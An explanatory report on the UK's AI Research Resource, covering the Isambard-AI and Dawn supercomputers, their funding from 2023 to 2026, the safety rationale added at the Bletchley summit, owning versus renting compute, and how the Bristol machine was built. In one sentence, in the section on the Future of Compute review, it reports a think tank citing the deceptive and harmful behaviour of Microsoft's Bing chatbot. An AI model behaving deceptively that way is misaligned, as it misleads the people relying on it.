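# The UK's AI Research Resource: the Isambard-AI and Dawn supercomputers and the case for public computing in AI safety

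## Why the UK decided in 2023 to buy computers for AI research

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the British government's set of publicly funded supercomputers for artificial intelligence (AI) research. It began as two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge, and researchers in universities, companies and public bodies can apply for time on them. The government announced both in 2023. That November, at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, it tripled the budget to £300 million and said the machines would help make advanced AI safe. Ministers had decided to buy computers for AI research nearly eight months earlier for other reasons, mostly to do with science and economic growth.

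### Chips, hours and speeds

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Running or adjusting the model means repeatedly multiplying and adding those numbers, and most of these calculations can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor works through a few streams of varied instructions, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), first developed to draw images on screens, does thousands of simple calculations at once, which makes it orders of magnitude faster for AI. GPUs and similar chips are also called accelerators or AI chips. The American company Nvidia makes most of them, including the V100 (2017), A100 (2020) and H100 (2022).

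How many chips a researcher needs depends on the job. In training, a program shows the model some data, measures the error in its output, adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. The chips have to combine their results constantly, so the largest training runs need thousands of them on one very fast network for weeks or months. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished model, takes fewer chips and less time. Inference runs the model without changing its weights. It needs enough chips to hold the model in memory, and more if there are many questions to answer. An evaluation, meaning a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, is mostly inference repeated over many test questions, so testing a large model usually takes far less computing than training it did. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes how the Bristol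 machine was designed for this whole range of jobs, from one chip for an hour to thousands of chips for months.

Operators allocate time on such machines in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. French researchers used roughly 1.1 million GPU-hours to train the language model BLOOM on 384 A100s over four months. GPU-hours don't account for the quality of the chip, and an H100 does much more work in an hour than a V100.

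Speed has a separate unit, FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. These operations are calculations on numbers with a fractional part. A leading smartphone does about a trillion (10^12) a second, a petaflop machine 10^15 and an exaflop machine 10^18.

These figures mean little unless the precision of the calculations is also stated. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values. Climate simulations generally need 64-bit numbers because each step builds on the one before, so rounding errors would grow. Neural networks tolerate much lower precision, and a chip can do many more low-precision calculations per second. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips reach about 21 exaflops at 8 bits and about 250 petaflops at 64 bits, which is 84 times slower. "Exascale" conventionally refers to 64-bit speed, and by that measure Isambard-AI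 is about a quarter of an exascale machine.

### What British researchers had before

At the start of 2023 the UK's most powerful public computer was ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, which ran at about 20 petaflops and ranked 28th in the world. It used ordinary processors, which suit simulation but do little for AI. People who needed AI chips used the few smaller systems that had them. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) counted 984 A100 chips open to researchers across the country: 456 in a system named Tursa, 320 in Wilkes3 at Cambridge and 208 in Baskerville. A fourth system, JADE, had 504 of the older V100s. A year later, McIntosh-Smith and his co-authors also wrote that the largest British systems had had a few hundred previous-generation chips each.

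Those systems were also full or nearly full. Baskerville averaged 82% use in 2022, and the practical ceiling is not much above 80%. The Cambridge facility was fully booked six months ahead. By comparison, Italy's Leonardo had about 14,000 A100s and the American machine Perlmutter had about 6,000, though AI researchers shared both with other scientists. Meta was using 21,400 A100s in 2022.

The review describes one project affected by the shortage. In 2020 researchers from Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind found a way to use neural networks to approximate the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of chemistry. The work took 850,000 GPU-hours, which would have occupied all 984 of the British A100s for 36 days, running continuously. The industrial partners could not open their internal systems to the project, and commercial cloud (renting machines over the internet) cost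 too much and lacked fast enough links between chips. The team used a German supercomputer, JUWELS Booster, instead. However, many of the European machines open to British researchers were due to close by 2027, and the UK had no right to use their successors.

### The Future of Compute review

The UK government opened its *Future of Compute Review* in June 2022, under Boris Johnson, and the review's panel reported on 6 March 2023, under Rishi Sunak. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, led the panel. The other four members were Sue Daley of the trade association techUK, Shaheen Sayed of the consultancy Accenture, Graham Spittle of the University of Edinburgh and Anne Trefethen of the University of Oxford.

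The panel concluded that Britain had fallen behind and had no plan for catching up. The country had been level with Japan in 2005, but by November 2022 it ranked tenth and held 1.3% of the world's computing capacity. That percentage is only a rough guide, because the panel drew its international comparisons from the Top500, which ranks supercomputers by 64-bit speed and leaves out machines whose owners do not enter them. It is also a poor measure of capacity for AI. The count of AI chips is better evidence for the part of the argument that led to Isambard-AI and Dawn.

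The panel made ten recommendations, on matters from skills to energy use, and two of them were for large new machines. In the fourth, the panel called for an exascale computer by 2026, with a first stage of at least 250 petaflops straight away. In the sixth, it called for a "UK AI Research Resource" by the summer of 2023, with at least 3,000 top-grade AI chips, useful datasets and skilled staff. Any AI researcher in the country could run small experiments on it, and larger projects would compete for time. Because a few months was too short to build it, the panel suggested renting commercial cloud computing in the meantime.

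The panel based its figure of 3,000 chips on what British academics already had, what competing countries were buying, and the size of large training runs, but it showed no calculation. The figure was about three times the existing stock of A100s. With 3,000 A100s, a British team could have repeated the training of BLOOM in a little over two weeks. That would have been a respectable academic machine, but it would not have brought universities level with the leading companies. The panel acknowledged this, quoting a suggestion from the AI company Anthropic that the American public sector would need about 100,000 chips to be truly competitive with private laboratories.

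Most of the reasons were about science and money. The panel expected more computing to help researchers find drugs and model the climate, and to raise productivity. It said private investors would not pay for the riskiest machines on their own. It cited forecasts that three earlier British supercomputers would return between 6.5 and 19.5 times their cost, but two of those had little to do with AI, and the panel gave no such figure for the two machines it was proposing. It also warned that AI researchers were leaving universities or the country because they lacked chips, though it conceded that the evidence was anecdotal. The panel also argued, on political grounds, that the UK needed enough computing of its own to steer the development of advanced AI in line with its values.

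### How much the review had to do with AI safety

The risks of AI take up one sentence and one paragraph of a very long text, and none of the ten recommendations deals with them. (The ninth is about security, but in the sense of keeping hackers out.)

In a passage on university researchers, the panel said that some could work only by borrowing machines from companies or foreign partners, which made them less independent, and that this "has implications for oversight and safety". In a later paragraph, part of the case for more AI chips, the panel noted that AI research increasingly has harmful as well as useful applications, and said the government "may wish to consider" ethics and safety oversight for it. It also suggested support for research into technical ways of monitoring how people use large computers to train advanced systems.

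In the paragraph, the panel treats a public supercomputer as something that may need monitoring, because somebody could build a dangerous system on it. In the sentence, it begins to make the opposite argument, that outsiders need their own computers to check the companies' work. The panel didn't develop this second argument, which is much closer to the one ministers adopted in November.

Specialists in AI risk at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected that the review acknowledged "novel risks" in a short paragraph but proposed nothing practical about them. They wanted the government to treat computing as a point of control over the most dangerous AI work, arguing that large computers are centralised, easy to count and hard to copy. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues made four proposals, including tiered access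 to public computing and a duty on AI companies to report training runs, perhaps with licences later. The full text, hosted by the research centre GovAI (2023), cites the deceptive and harmful behaviour of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot as a sign of how hard it is to predict what large models can do.

The safety purpose came afterwards. According to McIntosh-Smith et al.'s account of the Bristol machine, safety research became one of Isambard-AI's priorities because the government had announced the machine shortly before the Bletchley summit.

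### The Spring Budget of 2023

The Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, responded within nine days. In the UK government's *Spring Budget 2023*, on 15 March, he promised "in the region of £900 million" for both an exascale supercomputer and an AI Research Resource, with spending to start that year. The stated benefits were a better understanding of climate change, new drugs and the potential of AI. The next day's press release, the UK government's *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science* (2023), repeated all three and did not mention AI safety.

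The promise was subject to "the usual business case processes", the Treasury's checks on whether a project is worth its cost. When an MP asked which department's budget would supply the money, and when, the science minister George Freeman (2023) replied in the written answer *ICT* that details would follow once those checks were complete. Coveney and fellow supercomputing specialists, in *The UK’s lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute*, could not tell whether the government meant to buy a separate machine for AI or was only observing that an exascale machine full of GPUs would be well suited to AI.

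The Budget passage doesn't give a separate figure for AI. The usual figure, £100 million, comes from UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* (2023), a November announcement that attributed the sum to the Spring Budget. It is consistent with the other figures, since the exascale project was later priced at £800 million. By those figures, AI research accounted for about a ninth of the planned spending. The AI part survived when the next government cancelled the exascale machine in 2024.

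### The public bodies and their changes of name

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak created in February 2023 from parts of two older ministries, set up and funded the AI Research Resource. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds most British academic research, pays for national and regional supercomputers and runs many of the competitions for time on them.

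The government's AI risk team also dates back to the Spring Budget, where Hunt confirmed a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Its first stated aim was to build British capability in these models. By the autumn it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, charged with assessing the dangers of the most advanced systems. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

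Andy Burnham abolished DSIT when he became prime minister in July 2026. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Department for Business and Trade took on science and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), while AISI and responsibility for AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. BIST appears to have inherited the computers, since it published the first official evaluation of the AI Research Resource. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reported on that evaluation in November. The computers would now be in a different department from AISI, the government's own safety testers, though one minister used to be responsible for both.

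### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- 6 March 2023: Ghahramani's panel recommends an AI Research Resource of at least 3,000 chips and an exascale computer.
- 15 March 2023: Hunt promises about £900 million for the two.
- 13 September 2023: The government awards Isambard-AI to Bristol.
- 1 November 2023: On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ministers raise the budget for the AI Research Resource to £300 million and add Dawn, in Cambridge.
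- March 2024: Engineers in Bristol switch on the first 168 chips of Isambard-AI.
- August 2024: A new Labour government drops the exascale machine planned for Edinburgh.
- January 2025: Ministers accept a recommendation to expand public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030, as SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) reported.
- June 2025: The government returns to Edinburgh with up to £750 million for a new supercomputer, ten months after the cancellation by the reckoning of Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with 750m funding pledge*.
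- July 2025: DSIT and UKRI publish a "compute roadmap" with £1 billion for the twentyfold expansion, and the full Isambard-AI opens.
- July 2026: Burnham abolishes DSIT.
- November 2026: BIST publishes the first evaluation of the AI Research Resource.

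## The November 2023 announcement: £300 million and the promise of safety research

The government had chosen Bristol as the home of Isambard-AI seven weeks before the Bletchley summit opened on 1 November 2023, and the university had already hired Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) to build it. On the first day of the summit, Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, announced more money, a second computer and a new reason for having the machines, which was AI safety. Her press release, the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, lists safety ahead of every other use, saying that researchers would use the computers to work out how to make the most advanced models safe and to pursue other breakthroughs.

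### What the government promised

Donelan raised the budget from March's £100 million to £300 million, of which £225 million was for Isambard-AI.

The press release said Isambard-AI would be ten times faster than Britain's quickest machine. This compares 64-bit speeds of over 200 petaflops for Isambard-AI and 20 for ARCHER2. Using a different measure, the press release also said the two new machines together would have more than thirty times the capacity of the country's largest public AI computing tools, but the government did not show how it got that number. UKRI's announcement of the same investment said the whole country's AI supercomputing capacity would increase "at least" thirtyfold. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues later credited Isambard-AI alone with an increase of about that size over the country's entire previous capacity.

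The number of chips rose between six- and sevenfold, from the 984 A100s that British researchers had at the start of 2023 to about 6,500 in Isambard-AI and Dawn. The rest of the thirtyfold increase has to come from faster chips and lower-precision arithmetic. By Nvidia's ratings, an H100 is about three times as fast as an A100 when both use 16-bit numbers, and about six times as fast if the H100 uses 8-bit numbers. The Bristol team gave its thirtyfold figure alongside the machine's 8-bit speed, so the team probably assumed the lower precision. At equal precision, the increase was more like fifteen- to twentyfold.

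Dawn was due to start within two months and the whole resource by summer 2024, but both dates slipped. In July 2024, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, Isambard-AI was still under construction and Dawn was open only to some early users. Donelan also promised to connect the two machines. UKRI planned to do this with a shared layer of cloud software that would let a researcher use both at once.

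The most specific promise about safety was "priority access" to the machines for the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government's AI risk team, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The Taskforce would use them to study the dangers of the most advanced models, including their possible use in making bioweapons and mounting cyberattacks. During the summit the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the UK government's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised the new body the same access.

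Neither document specifies a number of GPU-hours, a share of the machine, or a rule for whose work gives way when the machine is full, so the promise is hard to enforce. Priority affects other users only when the machine is full, and then it means displacing projects such as cancer or climate research. Even a small reserved share would have been very useful. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year if they ran continuously, and 5% of that is more than twice what it took to train BLOOM.

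Besides safety, Donelan listed drug discovery and clean energy as uses of the two machines, and fusion, healthcare and climate modelling as targets for Dawn. The people who would run or use the computers talked about subjects like these rather than safety. *New supercomputers will put the UK 'first in the queue'*, Duckett's report for The Chemical Engineer, quoted Simon McIntosh-Smith, the director of the Bristol facility, on robotics, big data, climate research and drug discovery. It also quoted Rob Akers of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a partner in Dawn, who hoped the machine would help bring fusion power to the grid in the 2040s. The article's statements about safety testing come from the government.

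### How the sums fit together

At least seven different sums of money appear in accounts of the AI Research Resource, and some that look alike are unrelated.

The £100 million announced in March 2023 was not enough to pay for the version of Isambard-AI that Bristol ordered. The university had proposed a machine of 3,000 chips in July, and DSIT then asked for one as large as the site's electricity supply would allow, which was 5,448 chips. HPE won the contract in mid-October. So ministers had almost certainly decided to spend well over £100 million at least two weeks before the summit at Bletchley, and used the summit to announce it. Isambard-AI accounted for £225 million of the new £300 million total, leaving £75 million for Dawn, the connection between the machines and anything else. The press release has no figure for Dawn.

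McIntosh-Smith and his co-authors estimate that the Bristol machine's hardware cost over £200 million, including the prefabricated data centre and its power and cooling equipment. This is close to the official £225 million. Electricity and staff over an expected life of five or six years bring their total to over £300 million. That is the lifetime cost of one machine, and its similarity to the £300 million budget for two is a coincidence. The difference between their two totals implies running costs of very roughly £12 million to £20 million a year. If those estimates are right, £300 million was not enough to buy both computers and run them until they wear out, and later budgets have to cover the rest.

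The figure of £250 million comes from the officials who commissioned the programme's first evaluation. In their award notice on the government's procurement website, Contracts Finder (2025), they called the AI Research Resource "a £250m project" consisting of the Cambridge and Bristol investments. Salmon gave the same sum for the initial stage when he reported the evaluation's results in November 2026. But in June 2025, four months after the notice, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025) still described the two machines as the "first £300 million phase" of the programme. None of these pages gives a reason for the £50 million difference. The government may have paid £250 million for the machines, with some running costs or unspent money making up the rest, but this is a guess. UKRI has since promised a separate £250 million for cloud computing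 under its AI strategy.

Three weeks after Bletchley, the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, used his Autumn Statement to add £500 million over two years to expand the AI Research Resource beyond the first two machines. The BBC's *£500m for AI 'innovation centres' announced by chancellor* quoted him on "the success of the supercomputing centres in Edinburgh and Bristol". Edinburgh already had the ARCHER2 supercomputer, but builders in Bristol only started preparing the ground in the last week of that November.

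DSIT also gave different reasons for the £500 million. In *Science, Innovation and Technology backed in Chancellor’s 2023 Autumn Statement* (2023), it said the money would help scientists understand climate change and discover drugs, and would give start-ups the computing they needed to become more productive. It did not mention AI safety as a reason, although the same secretary of state had made safety the programme's first purpose on 1 November.

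The largest sum linked to the institute's priority access, £1.5 billion of compute, also dates from the Autumn Statement. According to Times Higher Education's *Autumn statement*, the Treasury said the new £500 million brought "total planned investment in compute to more than £1.5 billion", and that researchers and smaller companies would use it to develop new foundation models. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Autumn Statement 2023* (2023) added the £500 million to the Spring Budget's £900 million, which makes only £1.4 billion. Adding the extra £200 million from Bletchley gives £1.6 billion, which fits the Treasury's wording, so the Treasury most likely counted all three sums.

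If so, about half of the £1.5 billion was for the exascale machine in Edinburgh. DSIT had said that this machine would also be used for AI safety research, as MLex's *AI safety research a focus of planned UK supercomputer* reported, but it was to be a general machine for all the sciences. The priority access promised at Bletchley covered only the AI Research Resource. Most of the £1.5 billion was only planned, and when the Labour government dropped both the exascale machine and the £500 million expansion in August 2024, the £300 million for Isambard-AI and Dawn remained.

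### The argument for public computers in safety research

Ministers never set out step by step why making AI safe called for publicly owned supercomputers. Most of the steps are in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, though, and put together they run roughly as follows:

1. The state has to understand advanced AI models independently of the companies that make them.
2. Some of the work this involves needs large computers.
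3. Academics and officials cannot get enough time on such computers in other ways.
4. So the government should buy some.

The government's strongest argument was the need for independent testing. It pointed out that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced models, mostly inside the companies that had built them, and that nobody outside could verify the results. The companies had no common standard for these tests. Some tests, such as checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon, also require secret knowledge that only governments have.

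Computers alone could not provide this independence. The policy paper states that the institute's work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", which the leading companies had pledged voluntarily. If a company withdrew access, the institute could not test its model. The institute also needed researchers who could use the computers. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had one AI researcher, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024). By February 2024 the institute had hired 23 technical researchers, according to Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), and by May it had more than 30.

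Whether safety research needs large computers depends on the kind of research and on whether the researcher has access to the model's weights. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone with enough chips can run, alter or examine these open-weight models. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let people send in questions.

Training models from scratch makes the best case for a supercomputer. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes a model less dangerous. The obvious experiment is to train two models that differ only in their data and compare them. The researcher can't do this by querying a finished product. The government had such experiments in mind when it proposed that the institute study the effects of human curation and of synthetic data (text generated by other models).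 These experiments can be large. BLOOM's training run would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about eight days, even if its chips were no faster than A100s. Researchers usually train much smaller models, but they need many of them because comparing a single pair gives only weak evidence.

Altering an open-weight model takes far fewer chips. An evaluator might fine-tune one to remove its safeguards and then test how much it could help a determined criminal. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models, but on the companies' own servers, where they can see the data. This is awkward when the data concern pathogens. The tools the government wanted the institute to build included secure ways to fine-tune models on sensitive data.

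Inspecting a model, which means recording the numbers inside it as it works and trying to find out what they represent, also requires the weights. The main constraint is memory. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on two of Isambard-AI's chips. A model with a trillion weights needs about two dozen chips. A research group doing this all year would want more chips than that, but not thousands.

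An evaluator needs hardly any chips to question a closed model, because the company's own computers do the inference. The evaluator has to pay for the answers (or persuade the company to waive the bill), store them and mark them. In 2023 the most advanced models were closed, and these were the models the government most wanted to test before release. The case for public computing is therefore strong for experiments on how training shapes behaviour, and reasonably strong for work on open weights, where a few hundred chips would allow a lot of research. It is weakest for testing the most advanced models, the job that gave the Taskforce its priority access.

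Evidence from other countries also suggests that most users need less computing power than the headlines imply. Davies and Vipra (2025) compared public computing schemes around the world in *Computing Commons*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches how AI and data affect society. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts, who told them that most researchers and start-ups mainly need small clusters of GPUs for development work. A big machine can still be useful for this, because a few hundred small jobs will fill one. But the case for Isambard-AI's size, rather than for having the machine at all, rests mostly on big training runs.

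The claim that outsiders cannot get computing elsewhere had wide support. Davies and Vipra described universities as effectively locked out of the most computationally intensive AI research. As a result, they wrote, talented people leave for industry, which weakens independent research and outside assessment of the companies' models. They gave safety research as one example of work that companies may neglect because it does not match their commercial priorities. In the United States, the NAIRR Task Force's *NAIRR TF Final Report 2023* (2023) had already made a similar case to Congress, arguing that a national research resource could help with the auditing, testing and safety of AI, partly by widening the range of people who work on them.

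None of this establishes that the government had to own the computers. It could have given academics and officials the money to rent them.

### Would renting have been better?

The Future of Compute panel had itself suggested renting chips from commercial cloud companies until the AI Research Resource was ready.

Based on the Bristol team's figures, Isambard-AI will deliver roughly 190 million to 230 million GPU-hours if it is busy 80% of the time for five or six years. At £300 million, that works out to £1.30 to £1.60 per GPU-hour, or a little more, since the team put the cost at "over" £300 million. Cloud companies generally charged well above this in 2023, when H100s were scarce, though a government buying in bulk might have negotiated a lower price. Owning the machine was probably cheaper than renting if it stays busy, but at 40% use the cost per GPU-hour would double and the advantage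 could disappear.

Renting chips could have provided computing power much sooner than building a supercomputer. According to Duckett, the institute's first task was to be ready to test new models due in 2024, before their release. The full Isambard-AI did not open until July 2025, twenty months after the summit.

Ownership also commits a government to one type of chip for years. Some of the people Davies and Vipra interviewed now think ARCHER2 was the "wrong bet" because it has no GPUs. Isambard-AI suits AI much better, but it is ageing too. Salmon noted that it slipped from eleventh to fifteenth in the world ranking between November 2025 and November 2026. Davies and Vipra pointed out that vouchers for cloud time let governments avoid such specific choices and shift some of the risk to private companies.

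They object that vouchers give the public less control and may simply subsidise the companies that already dominate the market. They list safety research among the things that state-provided AI computers are good for, but not among those that vouchers are good for. Control is a particular concern for safety work because Google, Microsoft and Amazon, three of the biggest cloud companies, also develop advanced models or have large stakes in firms that do. An evaluator who rents from one of them may be running confidential tests of a company's models on that company's computers.

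But Davies and Vipra did not think a government could escape this market by buying machines. They warned that public purchases of AI hardware can funnel public funds into companies that are already close to monopolies, and much of the money for Isambard-AI went on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia was enthusiastic, and UKTN's *UK triples funding for supercomputers in Cambridge and Bristol* quoted its vice president Ian Buck on "the importance for nations to create their own infrastructure".

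In the pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which Lawfare described, the American government combined time on federal supercomputers with cloud credits and other resources donated by companies including Microsoft and Nvidia. By Davies and Vipra's figures, $30 million of federal money brought in $80 million from the private sector. That is a good bargain for science in general, but depending on the technology industry's donations is less comfortable for research meant to check the industry's products.

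Since 2023, defenders of British ownership have talked more about dependence on other countries. The University of Bristol, which runs Isambard-AI, argues in *UK Sovereign AI* that a country renting its AI from abroad leaves "the off switch" in someone else's hands. It was responding to the White House, which in June 2026 briefly barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, also took the ban as proof that the threat is real. This is a better argument for having British models than for having British chips, because nobody in Bristol could have run Anthropic's models without the weights, which Anthropic does not publish. A public computer would only have let people carry on using open-weight models or train their own. If the ban had extended to the government's evaluators, it would also have stopped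 their tests of those two models.

The government seems to have decided to have both supercomputers and cloud computing. The £250 million that UKRI has promised for the AI Research Resource's cloud capacity will supplement the machines.

### Faster chips for everyone

Researchers can use Isambard-AI either to make AI safer or to make it more capable, so a public supercomputer might speed up the development that safety researchers are struggling to keep pace with. The Treasury gave some grounds for this objection when it said that the £500 million would help researchers and companies develop new foundation models.

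One reply is that Isambard-AI is too small to have advanced frontier AI much. Meta alone had about four times as many chips in 2022, though older ones, and Isambard-AI's time is split among hundreds of projects. That seems right, but it also weakens any claim that the machine will do great things for safety. If it is too small to produce a leading model, it is also too small for studying how a leading model's behaviour develops during training. Safety researchers have to hope that what they learn from smaller models carries over to larger ones.

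A better reply is that the government can decide who uses the machine and on what terms. In spring 2023, Whittlestone and her co-authors had asked for tiered access to public computing, with more checks on riskier work. Davies and Vipra suggested that public schemes could make safety testing and responsible practices a condition of use. Most of the governments they studied were exploring conditions on use, but the most common requirements were open publication and particular licences, which do little to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities and could even help it. Donelan's press release contained no such conditions, only a promise that the Taskforce would have priority. That priority determines who goes first when two projects compete, but doesn't restrict what other users may do.

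### A plan made for science

Sceptics can also say that ministers attached safety to a project they had already approved for other reasons, and the dates support them. The Future of Compute panel had made its case on science and economic growth, and HPE had its contract before the summit. Even *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* first mentions Isambard-AI as an example of how Britain was seizing the opportunities of AI, next to a trial of AI in breast cancer screening, and describes its use to the institute only much later. In *Second Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (Buckley, 2024), Hogarth's team counted the establishment of Isambard-AI among its advances in foundational safety research, though the machine had no working chips in Bristol at the time.

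Safety could be a real purpose of the project even though it was added late. Governments often find a good second use for something they were going to buy anyway, and chips that suit drug discovery suit experiments on language models just as well. The late addition would matter only if it affected who got time on the machine, and the government's promise of "priority access" was too vague to rule that out. It guaranteed safety researchers no specific number of hours, while the other scientists already had established funders and a queue of projects.

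The order of the aims had changed by February 2025, when officials hired the consultancy London Economics to evaluate the programme for £265,000. On Contracts Finder, they described the programme's objective as better public access to compute, leading to more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider adoption of AI and, last, "safer AI".

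## Isambard-AI in Bristol: what was built, how fast and how large

The University of Bristol won Isambard-AI largely because it had a site ready. In the summer of 2023 its engineers were already preparing to install Isambard 3, a smaller supercomputer made of ordinary processors, in a car park on the edge of the city. The site had enough space and electricity for a much larger machine.

### From the first call to the contract

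At the start of July 2023 the government asked the operators of British supercomputers whether any of them could provide space, power and staff for a large AI machine within twelve months. Bristol replied in mid-July with a proposal for 3,000 chips, the minimum that the Future of Compute panel had recommended in March. Officials at DSIT held their first call with the university on 18 August. After a few weeks of discussion, they asked for the largest machine that the site's 5 megawatts could run.

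The government announced the award on 13 September, before Bristol had chosen a supplier. The university then ran a quick competition and signed a contract with HPE in mid-October. HPE and Nvidia found they could fit 5,448 chips within the 5 megawatts, over 80% more than Bristol had first proposed. In McIntosh-Smith and colleagues' account, the local power supply limited the machine's size, and nobody seems to have estimated how much computing British researchers needed.

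The team chose Nvidia's H100 because it was the most capable chip with mature AI software in autumn 2023. They bought it as Grace Hopper, a package that joins an H100 to an ordinary processor called Grace. Each package costs about £25,000, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. At that price, the packages account for roughly £136 million of the £225 million budget.

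### A data centre in a car park

The first two Isambard machines ran at the Met Office in Exeter, but that site was not available for the third. The team moved to a car park at the National Composites Centre, on a science park outside Bristol, partly because planning permission takes eight weeks there, compared with at least six months in the city centre.

A conventional building would have taken too long, so the university bought a prefabricated data centre. A factory makes the rooms, with their power and cooling equipment, and a crew joins them together on a concrete base. The module for the first 168 chips arrived on lorries on 11 March 2024. The crew assembled it in 24 hours, and engineers switched on the computer inside it on 26 March.

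The plot for the main machine measured only 15.6 by 35 metres and had to hold transformers and chillers as well as computers. HPE's cabinets take 440 chips each, so the second phase's 5,280 chips fit in twelve cabinets. The Nvidia design that McIntosh-Smith and his co-authors used for comparison takes 32 chips per cabinet and would have needed 165.

A cabinet that dense can draw up to 400 kilowatts, so the engineers chose to cool it with liquid rather than air. Metal plates sit directly on the chips, and liquid flows through them in a closed loop. The supply water can be as warm as 32°C, so in Bristol's climate the outside air can cool it nearly all year without refrigeration. Based on figures in the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, cooling adds about 6% to the computer's own electricity use. Efficient cooling also leaves power for more chips under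 the fixed 5-megawatt limit.

### Four chips to a node

Isambard-AI has 1,362 nodes, each containing four Grace Hopper packages. Each package has 96 gigabytes of fast memory attached to the H100 and 120 gigabytes of slower memory attached to the Grace processor. The four packages in a node can address all their memory as a single pool of 864 gigabytes, which helps with models too large for one chip.

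Every package also has its own connection to the network between nodes. This matters most in training, when the chips must constantly combine their results and a slow network would leave them idle. Each connection carries 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second, while the link between the two processors inside a package carries about 900 gigabytes a second. Programmers therefore try to split up a large model so that the heaviest traffic stays within a node.

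Isambard-AI also needs fast storage, because a long training run regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its current state, so that a fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. The main store holds about 20 petabytes on flash drives and is expected to write nearly 2,000 gigabytes a second. At that rate, saving a one-terabyte checkpoint takes well under a second, though real jobs rarely reach the maximum speed. A second, smaller store gives separate groups of users their own protected areas.

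### Logging in, and keeping users apart

Supercomputer users traditionally type commands into a terminal and submit jobs to a queue. Many AI researchers have only used commercial cloud services, so the Bristol team built an interface that looks more like those. A researcher signs in on a website with a university account and can open a notebook, a web page for writing and running code. The software submits a job to the queue and connects the researcher to a chip when one is free. Users can also bring their own software in containers, packages that include everything a program needs to run.

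The Grace processors use the Arm instruction set, as phones do, while most servers use x86, and a program compiled for one will not run directly on the other. The machine's original login computers were x86, so the team turned two of the first phase's 42 nodes into login computers to spare users from dealing with both. This left eight fewer AI chips for computing jobs.

Isambard-AI can divide its nodes among groups of users, called tenants. Every packet of data on the network carries a label identifying its group, which users can neither see nor alter, and the network hardware blocks traffic between groups. Administrators need several forms of identification, and their access expires. McIntosh-Smith and his co-authors listed state-sponsored hackers and corporate espionage among the threats they had designed for.

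This separation matters for the government's safety evaluators, who might want to fine-tune a model on material about pathogens while a start-up trains a chatbot in the next cabinet. In 2024 the management software offered only what its developers call "soft" separation, with stricter separation planned. A year later the University of Bristol was still working towards certification for trusted research environments, the locked-down systems researchers use for confidential data, according to its *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025).

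Security has since become harder. In the summer of 2026, McIntosh-Smith said on the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Node to Node* podcast that exploits for old flaws in supercomputer software, once very rare, were appearing almost weekly because people were using AI to look for them. He also said that parts of the machine's software would take another year or so to reach the state his team wanted.

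### A year late

Ministers had promised the whole AI Research Resource by summer 2024. That summer Isambard-AI had 168 chips, 3% of its eventual total. The full machine opened in July 2025.

Bristol's schedule was less ambitious than the ministers'. In April 2024 McIntosh-Smith and his co-authors expected the first phase to be in regular use that summer and the full machine by the end of the year. But when the first phase entered the world rankings that year, Data Center Dynamics still gave the more optimistic date, reporting that the other 5,280 chips were due later that summer.

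The main construction work on Isambard-AI began on 3 June 2024. The University of Bristol's *Speed in every sense* (2025) describes the site at that time as "an empty car park" with Isambard 3 in it. Exactly a year later, the second phase was in place and engineers were starting to power it up. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, opened the machine on 17 July 2025, and the university dates its first "real users" to August. Isambard-AI was therefore about a year late by the government's timetable and seven or eight months late by Bristol's.

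The university's accounts of the build emphasise its speed and don't explain the delay. The dates suggest that the site was the main problem. The first phase could go into a data centre that Bristol was already buying for Isambard 3, so it was running within six months of the contract. The second phase needed a new 5-megawatt facility, and builders started on it more than seven months after HPE signed. Construction and installation then took another year, the time originally allowed for the whole project. A chip shortage could also have contributed, since Nvidia had far more orders than it could fill in 2024, but Bristol's published timeline contains no evidence of one.

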